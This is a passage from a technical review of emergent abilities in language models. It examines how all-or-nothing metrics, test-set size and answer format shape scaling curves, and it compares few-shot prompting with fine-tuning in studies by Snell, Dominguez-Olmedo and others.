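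At its steepest, the curve gains about 25a percentage points per doubling, where a is the exponent. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for pretraining loss, 0.076, that is only about 2 points. GPT-3's score on two-digit addition rose by 44 points in slightly less than one doubling, so the loss on these problems must have fallen far faster than the pretraining loss. All-or-nothing scoring alone can't turn the slow decline in pretraining loss into a jump that large.

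### Tests on sums, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. As the models got larger, exact-match accuracy jumped on the longer answers of four or five digits, while token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved steadily.

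They also examined the effect of small test sets. On a test with 100 questions, no score between 0% and 1% is possible. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score exactly zero on such a test about nine times in ten, and on a test with 2,000 questions about one time in seven. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Part of the flat stretch before a jump can therefore result from having too few test questions.

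These results can't establish a smooth curve any better than a jump, because they come from only four models, with almost five doublings in size between the two largest. Berti and colleagues add that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that the plot with the extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

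In a broader test on BIG-bench, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics ever showed emergence. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases among the tasks that Jason Wei had labelled emergent by hand. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks are scored in these two ways, because common metrics will account for many of the emergent cases whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps will appear by chance among the nearly 90,000 combinations of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families.

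The count of 5 metrics depends on a strict cutoff, which according to Berti and colleagues was a breakthroughness above 100. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% give a breakthroughness of just 8.5, despite the jump at the end. For a model family with three sizes, such as PaLM, breakthroughness cannot exceed 2, however large the jump. The hand-labelled cases are therefore better evidence than breakthroughness.

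In their last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped. Other networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. Their accuracy on single images rose smoothly, but the chance of getting five out of five right rose much more suddenly. These networks had learned their tasks directly from training data, without prompting, so all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump in a trained model as well as in a prompted one.

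### The same metric with different starting points

A fair comparison scores prompted and fine-tuned answers the same way, but a harsh metric still affects the two methods differently if one starts out less reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right. As the model grows, the accuracy of each step rises from 50% to 90% with prompting, and from 90% to 97% with fine-tuning.

| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
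|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 50% → 90% | 90% → 97% |
| All ten steps right | 0.1% → 34.9% | 34.9% → 73.7% |
| Difference in score | 34.8 points | 38.9 points |
| Ratio of scores | 357 | 2.1 |
| Gain in log-odds | 6.3 | 1.7 |

The fine-tuned score gained slightly more points, but the prompted gain is about 170 times as large when measured as a ratio and nearly four times as large in log-odds. Only the prompted curve fits the usual definition of emergence, because it starts near zero. Which curve is more abrupt therefore depends on whether "abrupt" means a large gain in points or a rise from nothing.

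Prompting did make more underlying progress in this example, with per-step accuracy rising 40 points against 7 for fine-tuning. To show the effect of the starting point more clearly, the next example has both methods progress equally fast. Under each, the log-odds of getting a step right rise by 1 with each doubling of model size, and fine-tuning always has the same head start.

| Model | Prompted, per step | Prompted, all ten | Fine-tuned, per step | Fine-tuned, all ten |
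|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.0% | 0.1% | 90.0% | 34.9% |
| Medium | 73.1% | 4.4% | 96.1% | 67.0% |
| Large | 88.1% | 28.1% | 98.5% | 86.1% |

The prompted curve bends sharply upwards, with a slope ratio of 5.6, while the fine-tuned curve flattens, with a ratio of 0.6. But both are parts of the same curve, about 2.2 doublings of model size apart. Prompted models would need to be larger to reach the same scores as fine-tuned ones, but their scores would rise no more steeply. The difference in shape here comes entirely from the range of sizes plotted.

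The contrast remains when the final scores are converted to log-odds, with the prompted score gaining 6.0 and the fine-tuned one 2.4. Only the accuracy per step shows that the two methods improved at the same pace, and few benchmarks record it. MBPP has the same problem, since its any-sample and per-sample scores gave differently shaped curves for the same answers.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

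Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some thresholds remained under a continuous metric, which suggests that the metric isn't the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved copies during training and tested them on twelve prompted tasks. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve.

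Eight tasks improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then climbed.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better, began to improve before the threshold, but they argue that this early gain didn't reflect knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that always gives A 100% gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, though neither uses the question. The trained models did no better than 0.75 until their loss fell below the threshold.

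The same point weakens one of the BIG-bench results. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that on four tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly. Du and colleagues calculated the Brier score a model would get on these tasks by giving every option equal probability, assuming that the published scores were divided by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model beat that score. Smooth improvement can therefore still include a threshold, because most of it can happen while models score worse than chance.

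Du and colleagues found that scores started to rise late, once the loss had fallen below 2.2 nats, and then climbed gradually. In the hinge formula of Snell and colleagues, this result supports a definite E, the loss at which the climb begins, but not an unusually large slope A. Du and colleagues rescored only the two exam benchmarks, so whether the threshold in mathematics would remain under a continuous metric is unknown. All the tasks used prompting, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuned models have thresholds at a different loss.

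Researchers have also observed steep rises in probability itself. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million parameters, through training. In one test, the model had to predict the next number in a sequence that had begun to repeat. The answer is a single token, so L is 1 and the metric has nothing to compound. The probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

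At the same moment, the model's attention patterns changed. These patterns determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the gain by transplanting the later copy's patterns into the earlier copy. This is strong evidence of a real change inside the model, although the change occurred over training time rather than with scale, and the models are tiny. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* likewise finds that results from different seeds stay clustered when measured with a continuous loss.

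Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and others that mixed invented biographies into web text. Whether a model learned the facts changed sharply with its size, even when the researchers measured validation loss. Berti and colleagues also list several BIG-bench tasks where performance jumps under partial-credit metrics, and French-to-English translation, where it jumps under BLEU. The translation example is weak because BLEU gives partial credit but isn't continuous. It multiplies together its scores for matching runs of one to four words, so a missing four-word match can bring the whole score to zero. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, even a perfect three-word translation scores zero.

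### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice accuracy involves only one choice per question, so p^L doesn't explain its irregularity. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for another cause in five model families and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute at each stage of its calculation:

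1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the correct option.
2. Rescale the probabilities so that the listed options add up to 1.
3. Convert the result to a Brier score, or to accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores at the first stage had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions, compared with only 40% at the second stage. Using the Brier score changed that share very little, and using accuracy lowered it. Other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

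Most of the predictability disappears at the second stage because the wrong options' probabilities enter the calculation there. Suppose a model gives the correct option 40%. If the three wrong options get 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 50%, it answers incorrectly. Forecasting the correct option's probability is therefore not enough to predict accuracy, and errors in forecasting the wrong options' probabilities don't cancel out over many questions. A continuous metric such as the Brier score may not help, because although it changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, the wrong options' probabilities change irregularly with scale.

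Du and colleagues object to using the first stage, the probability of the correct option, as the measure of ability, because the wrong options can become more probable at the same time. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, correct and incorrect options both became more probable for most of training and diverged only near the end. Before they diverge, the model is learning what answers look like but not which one is right. The first stage can therefore be the smoothest measure because it leaves out the difficult part of the task, telling right options from wrong ones.

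The way a tester presents the options also matters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes two common formats. In the letter format, the model sees all the options and answers with A, B, C or D. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option's full text. Published ARC-Challenge scores for three of Meta's Llama models, all tested with 25 worked examples, show how much the format changes a scaling curve.

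| Format | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 53.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Letter | 53.7% | 67.6% | 78.6% |

The third model leads the second by less than 1 point in one format and by 11 in the other. Gu and colleagues also found that MMLU scores in the letter format stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while scores in the cloze format were already improving. Some late starts therefore reflect the time a model takes to learn to answer with letters. A continuous metric doesn't remove this kind of threshold, because a model that can't use the letters won't give the correct letter more probability than the others.

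This could explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. But they report that RACE, which they presented in a similar way, improved from the start, and they think the difficulty of the questions explains the difference. The format could also explain why prompted scores start improving later than fine-tuned ones, since fine-tuning on a few thousand questions would teach a model to answer with letters. More generally, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that apparently harmless changes to an experiment can completely change the scaling trend.

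### Choosing a smooth measure beforehand

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that a smoother metric often removes a jump but doubts that this settles the matter. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they need a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result.

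For such tasks, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A user can't run a program that is 95% correct. Barak's main point, however, is that people may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it. A smooth curve found afterwards explains the jump but would not have helped anyone predict it. Without knowing the parts in advance, even an exact forecast of a new model's loss may not reveal which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

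Sometimes a suitable measure is available beforehand. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Taking the logarithm turns p^L into L times log p, which removes the compounding without requiring a list of the steps. But this method works only with models that sometimes succeed, and OpenAI noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that task losses require a fixed set of possible answers, and that it is unclear whether they track the performance people care about.

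Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, studied a task whose steps they did know. They wrote programs that generate questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs, with complete solutions. A date question might give a public holiday and an expression such as "the day before yesterday" and ask for the date in the lunar calendar. The date questions take five steps and the zodiac questions up to seven. They tested 20 models and had another model, GPT-4o, find the step where each incorrect answer went wrong.

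Final scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then rose sharply. Son and colleagues put the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is probably too high. They place the rise between two models, one of which has 14 billion parameters and would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to use that much compute.

Son and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the results of all but the top five models and extended the lines to those five. The forecasts were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only for the last. In the zodiac questions, the last step is a simple division, which smaller models can normally do. They therefore suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps and that no new ability had appeared.

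Their result supports using intermediate steps, but it fits the compounding formula imperfectly. If errors simply accumulate, the straight-line forecasts should get gradually worse from step to step instead of failing only at the end. Each type of question also has only 50 examples, so a model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero more than a fifth of the time. The models came from different developers, so training data and methods varied along with compute.

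### What remains after correcting for the metric

Since the compounding formula gives accuracy as $e^{-L\ell}$, the negative logarithm of accuracy is $L\ell$. For answers of a fixed length $L$, the percentage change in this number from one model to the next equals the percentage change in loss per token, $\ell$. This gives a rough way to remove the effect of exact-match scoring from GPT-3's addition results.

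For three-digit sums, the implied loss fell by about 5% per doubling of model size up to 6.7 billion parameters, by 49% per doubling between 6.7 and 13 billion, and by 48% per doubling between 13 and 175 billion. The loss therefore fell at about the same rate while accuracy rose from 8% to 80% as it had while accuracy rose from 1% to 8%. All-or-nothing scoring explains why the later rise looks so much bigger, but not why the loss began to fall faster at around 6.7 billion parameters. Two-digit sums show a similar change at the same model size, from about 10% per doubling to 74%.

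These estimates assume that all sums are equally hard and that errors are independent. Lucky guesses could also hide real progress among the smaller models, because a model that can only estimate the size of a sum will occasionally give the exact answer. The same calculation is even rougher for the 100 MBPP problems, because they varied so much in difficulty. Some of the bend remains there, since the implied loss fell by about 5% per doubling of training compute between the 8- and 68-billion-parameter models but by 19% per doubling in the last step.

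None of this separates prompting from fine-tuning, but comparing the steepness of their curves does. If the two methods differ only in their starting points, their curves should be equally steep wherever they pass through the same scores. The LLaMA results on GSM8K overlap enough to check this. The prompted score rose from 36% to 51% between 33 and 65 billion parameters, or about 16 points per doubling in size. The score after fine-tuning on the full training set passed through the same range between 7 and 33 billion parameters, at about 8 points per doubling.

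The prompted curve was therefore about twice as steep as the fine-tuned one at the same level of performance on the same test, and the metric can't explain that difference. But the prompted figure comes from a single step between two models, so the factor of two is uncertain.

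## Experiments that compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same models

The four LLaMA models tested on GSM8K all scored above chance, so they can't show the scale at which few-shot or fine-tuned scores first reach that level. Two larger studies can, and in both, fine-tuned scores rose above chance at a much smaller scale than few-shot scores. Snell and colleagues tested saved copies of three models with both methods, and a second group did the same with dozens of finished models from many developers. It is harder to establish whether few-shot scores also rise more steeply.

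### An earlier start after fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained each model on about 1 trillion tokens and published copies saved during training. Snell's group tested each copy with a few-shot prompt, and separately after fine-tuning it on the task, using MMLU, GSM8K, CoLA and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. MMLU has no proper training set, so they fine-tuned on its test questions and scored the models on its validation questions.

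As pretraining loss fell, few-shot and fine-tuned scores both stayed flat at first and then rose. Fine-tuned scores started rising at a higher loss, which means in a weaker model. Models of different sizes but equal loss performed similarly under both methods. Fine-tuning on more examples moved this starting point further towards weak models, and with the full CoLA training set every model was already past it.

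Three side experiments on MMLU tested what moves the emergence point. Giving the models five worked examples in the prompt instead of none made no meaningful difference to it. Prefix tuning, a relative of prompt tuning that trains a short artificial prefix and leaves the model's weights alone, didn't meaningfully move it either. It did raise the scores of models past the emergence point, which gives the hinge a steeper slope from the same start. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through a small and highly restricted change to its weights, moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning did, even in LoRA's most restricted form.

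Fine-tuning the weights on the training questions moved the start of the rise, but training only a prefix on the same questions did not. Snell and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may be necessary to move it. They could not get longer prefixes to train stably, and they did not try prompts with hundreds of examples, which might have had more effect.

### The emergence law, step by step

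The regular shift suggested a way to predict when few-shot scores will start to rise, using only models that are still at chance when prompted. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take six to nine saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model.
2. Fine-tune each copy on the whole training set and on random subsets of it, drawing each size of subset twice. For MMLU this comes to 78 fine-tuning runs.
3. Fit one formula to all the resulting scores.
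4. Put the number of examples in the few-shot prompt into the formula, and read off the predicted emergence point.
5. Compare it with the point where few-shot scores actually started to rise, found by fitting a hinge to the copies of all three sizes.

The formula is the hinge from before, except that its bend now depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

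L is pretraining loss, and A and B are again the slope and the floor. Snell and colleagues call E(D) the emergence law. C is the emergence point with a single example, because log D is then zero. k and α control how fast the point moves as examples are added. The fit gives more weight to runs with few examples because they are closest to the few-shot case.

With the invented values k = 0.001, α = 3 and C = 1.85, and natural logarithms, the law gives an emergence point of 1.85 nats for 5 examples, 1.91 for 50, 2.09 for 500 and 2.47 for 5,000. The curve is nearly flat at the low end, which fits the finding that prompts with no examples and with five start to work at the same loss. The flatness also helps explain why the predictions barely changed when the group entered twice the number of prompt examples, or even a somewhat larger multiple.

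Fine-tuning can raise a score without teaching the skill, because the model learns which answers are common. On GSM8K, always giving the most frequent answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues therefore included a term that allows fine-tuned models a higher floor than prompted ones, so that such gains would not be mistaken for emergence.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the reasoning because it applies the law to a prompt with five examples as if the model had been fine-tuned on five examples, although prompting changes no weights. No theory requires prompting and fine-tuning to have the same emergence point, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its predictions are.

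### How accurate the predictions were

| Task | Predicted emergence point (nats) | Actual | Error | 90% interval | Compute predicted ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9× |

All four errors are below 0.1 nats, the limit that Snell and colleagues had set for a successful prediction, and the error for CommonsenseQA is tiny. But in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the loss falls by 0.1 nats between the models with 13 and 34 billion parameters, so a prediction could count as a success and still be wrong about model size by a factor of 2.6.

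The 90% intervals are less convincing, because the actual emergence point lies outside them on MMLU and CoLA. Intervals estimated by refitting the law to random resamples of the results also missed it on both tasks. The rise came later than the interval allowed on MMLU and earlier on CoLA.

The last column shows how far ahead the method can predict emergence. To measure this, the group left out the most capable copies one by one and refitted the law until the error went above 0.1 nats. They then divided the compute used to train the first model that showed emergence by the compute used to train the best model still in the fit. On GSM8K, they counted the earliest successful fit even though a fit with one more copy had narrowly failed, with an error of 0.11 nats. A forecaster who didn't already know the outcome would not know which of these fits to trust.

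Failures were often large. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last copy raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The error also depended on the random choice of fine-tuning examples. When the group used only one of the two draws at each size, the CommonsenseQA error was 0.035 nats with one set of draws and 1.557 with the other. Of 18 refits with some of the data left out, 10 exceeded the error limit on CommonsenseQA and 2 on GSM8K. The evidence that the emergence point shifts is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the formula describing the shift.

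All the fitted copies also came from one pretraining run, in which the ability might have appeared unusually early or late. Baherwani and colleagues found that in tiny models, the random seed alone could determine whether an ability appeared at all. Loss may not capture everything that matters for fine-tuning, either. Springer and colleagues found that overtrained models became harder to fine-tune even as they kept improving in pretraining.

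### A forecast for competition programming

Snell and colleagues then tried the method on the APPS programming problems, a task that models of the time could not do. The 2021 comparison on APPS mixed different model families, but this one used the same three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for both prompting and fine-tuning.

With two worked examples in the prompt, the three models solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. With fine-tuning, accuracy again started to rise in weaker models. Extrapolating the emergence law to two examples suggested that few-shot accuracy would start to rise at a loss of 1.36 nats, about 0.14 below the largest model's loss.

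To turn this loss into a model size, the group fitted a scaling law to the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, all pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. The losses were 1.75, 1.675, 1.575 and 1.5 nats at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The fitted curve reaches 1.36 nats at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Resampling the results gave a wider range, from 225 to 830 billion.

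Neither range seems to include the uncertainty of the scaling law, which fits three adjustable values to only four data points. If the loss kept falling at its rate between 34 and 70 billion parameters, it would reach 1.36 nats at about 270 billion. The forecast also covers only the start of the rise, so a model of the predicted size would still solve hardly any problems.

No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to test the forecast, and models from other families can't test it either. Codex, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained heavily on code, had already solved 4.1% of the introductory APPS problems without fine-tuning on them. The figure of 325 billion parameters applies to LLaMA 2's pretraining mix, which its developers reportedly did not optimise for code.

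### An equal slope in loss

These experiments strongly support the claim that few-shot abilities appear later. The emergence law assumes that the curves are equally steep, since it uses a single slope, A, for every amount of fine-tuning data and for the few-shot case. Fitting it therefore can't show that the curves are otherwise identical, although the experiments are often taken to show this. The successful predictions don't test the assumption either, because Snell and colleagues compared only the position of the bend with the actual few-shot results.

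Even if the slopes were equal, they would be equal per nat of loss, whereas the original claim was about scale. Going from one to the other requires a formula for loss as a function of compute. Suppose loss has a floor plus one term for the number of parameters n and one for the number of training tokens t:

$$L = L_\infty + un^{-r} + vt^{-s}$$

Compute X is proportional to n times t. *Small-Scale Experiments* gives the result of choosing the best balance of the two for each compute budget. At that balance the two terms stay in a fixed ratio, so $n^{r}$ grows in proportion to $t^{s}$, and n grows as $X^{s/(r+s)}$. The loss above the floor is then a power law in compute:

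$$L(X) - L_\infty = bX^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{rs}{r+s}$$

Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains above the floor. Early doublings therefore remove more nats than later ones. Past its emergence point, a score gains A points for each nat, so its gain per doubling is approximately

$$A\,\gamma \ln 2\,(L - L_\infty)$$

At the start of the rise, L equals the emergence point E. The curve that starts at the higher loss is therefore the steeper one at its start, by a factor of

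$$\frac{E_{\text{fine-tuned}} - L_\infty}{E_{\text{few-shot}} - L_\infty}$$

This is the opposite of the original claim. The table uses an invented case with a loss floor of 1.4 nats, emergence points of 2.4 for fine-tuning and 1.9 for prompting, γ = 0.15 and a slope of 100 points per nat. It gives compute in doublings from the point where each curve rises above chance.

| Doublings after the curve's own start | Fine-tuned gain (points) | Few-shot gain (points) |
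|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 13.4 |

The few-shot curve starts 6.7 doublings of compute later, a hundredfold increase, and climbs half as fast. To be the steeper curve at its start, it would need a slope per nat more than twice that of the fine-tuned curve.

Besides their steepness at the start, the two curves can be compared by their steepness at the same model, where L is the same for both. If the slopes are equal, both scores gain equally once both curves are rising, so the fine-tuned score's lead stays constant, at 50 points in the example. Checking whether the lead stays constant therefore tests the equal-slope assumption without requiring the loss.

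The older evidence on that test is mixed. On MBPP, fine-tuning added about 10 points to the any-sample score at most model sizes, as equal slopes would predict, but the lead vanished at the largest size. On GSM8K, fully fine-tuned LLaMA models beat few-shot prompting by 25 points at 7 billion parameters and by 8 at 65 billion. Few-shot scores there rose about 1.7 times as fast as fine-tuned ones. The ratio is the same per nat of loss because both methods started from the same pretrained models.

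The amount of fine-tuning data also changed the slope. From the smallest to the largest LLaMA, the gain was 28 points with about 1,850 training problems, and 16 points with about 230 problems repeated many times. Using a single A for all amounts of data is at best an approximation on this benchmark. It may be more accurate close to the emergence point, where Snell and colleagues used it, than at scores of 50 or 60%.

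### The same task training for 56 models

A second study, by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), came to emergence through the problem of whether benchmark comparisons are fair. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, they argue that developers increasingly prepare models for the kinds of task in popular benchmarks, for example by mixing instructions and answers into the pretraining text. They call this training on the test task. It is different from leaking the test questions, and they regard it as legitimate, but it gives some models an advantage.

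The researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and estimated each model's pretraining compute from its size and number of training tokens. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more, often going from chance to well above it. A check on 36 models already tuned for instructions or chat gave similar results.

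To study emergence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the older models, which had probably seen less task training. They tested the models at several stages of fine-tuning and fitted a hinge function to the scores against the logarithm of pretraining compute. They also fitted a straight line, whose R² measures how close the scores come to a steady gain per doubling of compute over the whole range.

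| Benchmark | Fine-tuning examples | Emergence point (operations) | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

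Fine-tuning moved the emergence point on MMLU to 23 times less compute, or 4.5 doublings, which is the difference between the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 410 million parameters. On GSM8K, it moved the point to 17 times less compute. These shifts are large enough to change the conclusion about a whole model family. No Pythia model beat chance on MMLU when prompted, which suggested that making them bigger would not help, but after fine-tuning they improved along much the same line as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

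In an earlier abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote that emergence "largely" vanishes after this adjustment, while the published abstract says that it disappears gradually. The results support a more modest claim. Training on 64,000 examples moves emergence to models small enough to study with little compute, but the MMLU emergence point still lies within the range of tested models, and the smallest ones still score at chance.

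### What the straighter lines mean

Much of the rise in R² follows from the earlier start, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that fine-tuning makes progress less abrupt. Suppose models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ operations, and their scores lie exactly on a hinge. If the hinge bends at 1.3 × 10²², a straight line through all the scores has an R² of 0.77. Moving the bend to 5.6 × 10²⁰ while keeping the slope the same raises R² to 0.98, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement on MMLU. The same calculation for GSM8K raises R² from 0.71 to 0.95.

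The straight-line fits show that fine-tuned scores would be easier for a forecaster to extrapolate, since fewer models sit on the flat part. The hinge fits could reveal a change in steepness, because the researchers fitted a new slope at each stage, but they report where each hinge bends and not how steeply it rises.

The evidence on scatter is better. The researchers fitted a hinge to all 56 models, allowing for the difference between newer and older ones. It left 5.7% of the variation in MMLU scores unexplained before fine-tuning and 1.1% afterwards. On GSM8K, the unexplained share fell from 9.9% to 4.2%. These fits already allow for a flat stretch, so an earlier start can't produce the better fit in the same way. Fine-tuned scores therefore lay closer to their trend, as Austin and colleagues had suspected from their noisy prompted curves. But this scatter is between model families with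 different pretraining data, and fine-tuning may have less scatter to remove within a single family trained on the same data.

### Learning the skill or learning the format

It is less clear why fine-tuning has this effect. Snell and colleagues leave open whether it speeds up a real change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have evidence that, on multiple-choice tests, a good part of the effect comes from practice with the format.

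The researchers took two benchmarks that normally use the cloze format, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In that format, scores on both improved without a flat stretch, and newer models had no advantage. When they put the same questions in the letter format, scores stayed near chance until about 10²² to 10²³ operations, and newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The rise was still sharp when they used the Brier score instead of accuracy. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from other sources reduced the newer models' lead to about 1 point on both benchmarks.

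This preparation can be narrow, as shown by results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, and fine-tuning cut the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When the researchers deleted six wrong options from every MMLU-Pro question, fine-tuning cut the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

Format can't fully explain the results on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. A training set of 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a small model some mathematics. In that case, the fine-tuned curve partly reflects what a model can learn from new data, while the few-shot curve reflects what it learned in pretraining. An early emergence point after fine-tuning would then not mean that the pretrained model already had the ability.

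### Where the two studies agree and differ

The two studies agree closely on the basic result. In both, more task training moves the emergence point to weaker models on MMLU and GSM8K, but the curve remains hinge-shaped. Both also found that emergence on MMLU still appears with a continuous metric, and that pretraining data matter. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA pretrained on different text, using their loss on a third body of text as a common axis. Few-shot MMLU scores started to rise at a loss of 2.23 nats in the first version and 2.32 in the second.

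The studies' agreement is more valuable because they differ in method and purpose. Snell and colleagues kept the pretraining data fixed and fine-tuned on small amounts of data from the benchmark itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from many developers and fine-tuned on large amounts of data from elsewhere. Snell and colleagues use fine-tuning to predict the few-shot emergence point, while Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider that point distorted by unequal preparation and recommend the fine-tuned score as the fairer measure.

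They also assume different shapes after the bend. In the emergence law, the score is linear in loss, so the gain per doubling of compute shrinks as models grow. In the other study, the score is linear in the logarithm of compute, so the gain per doubling stays constant. The data barely distinguish the two shapes. With γ = 0.15, the loss-based curve would lose two-thirds of its steepness between 5.6 × 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ operations, and a straight line would still fit it with an R² of 0.98.

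The choice between the two shapes makes only a limited difference to the original claim, because if the slopes are equal, neither shape makes few-shot scores rise faster than fine-tuned ones. After their start, few-shot scores rise more slowly per doubling under the first shape and equally fast under the second. A steeper few-shot curve requires a larger slope, and the best sign of that remains the shrinking lead of fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K.

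### Follow-up work in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the emergence-law experiment in 2025 or 2026. However, Wang and Heckel (2026) show in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that fine-tuning examples aren't interchangeable, although the law counts them as if they were. They fine-tuned one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its score on MATH500, a test of competition mathematics, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. An emergence point found with one training set might therefore change with another of the same size.

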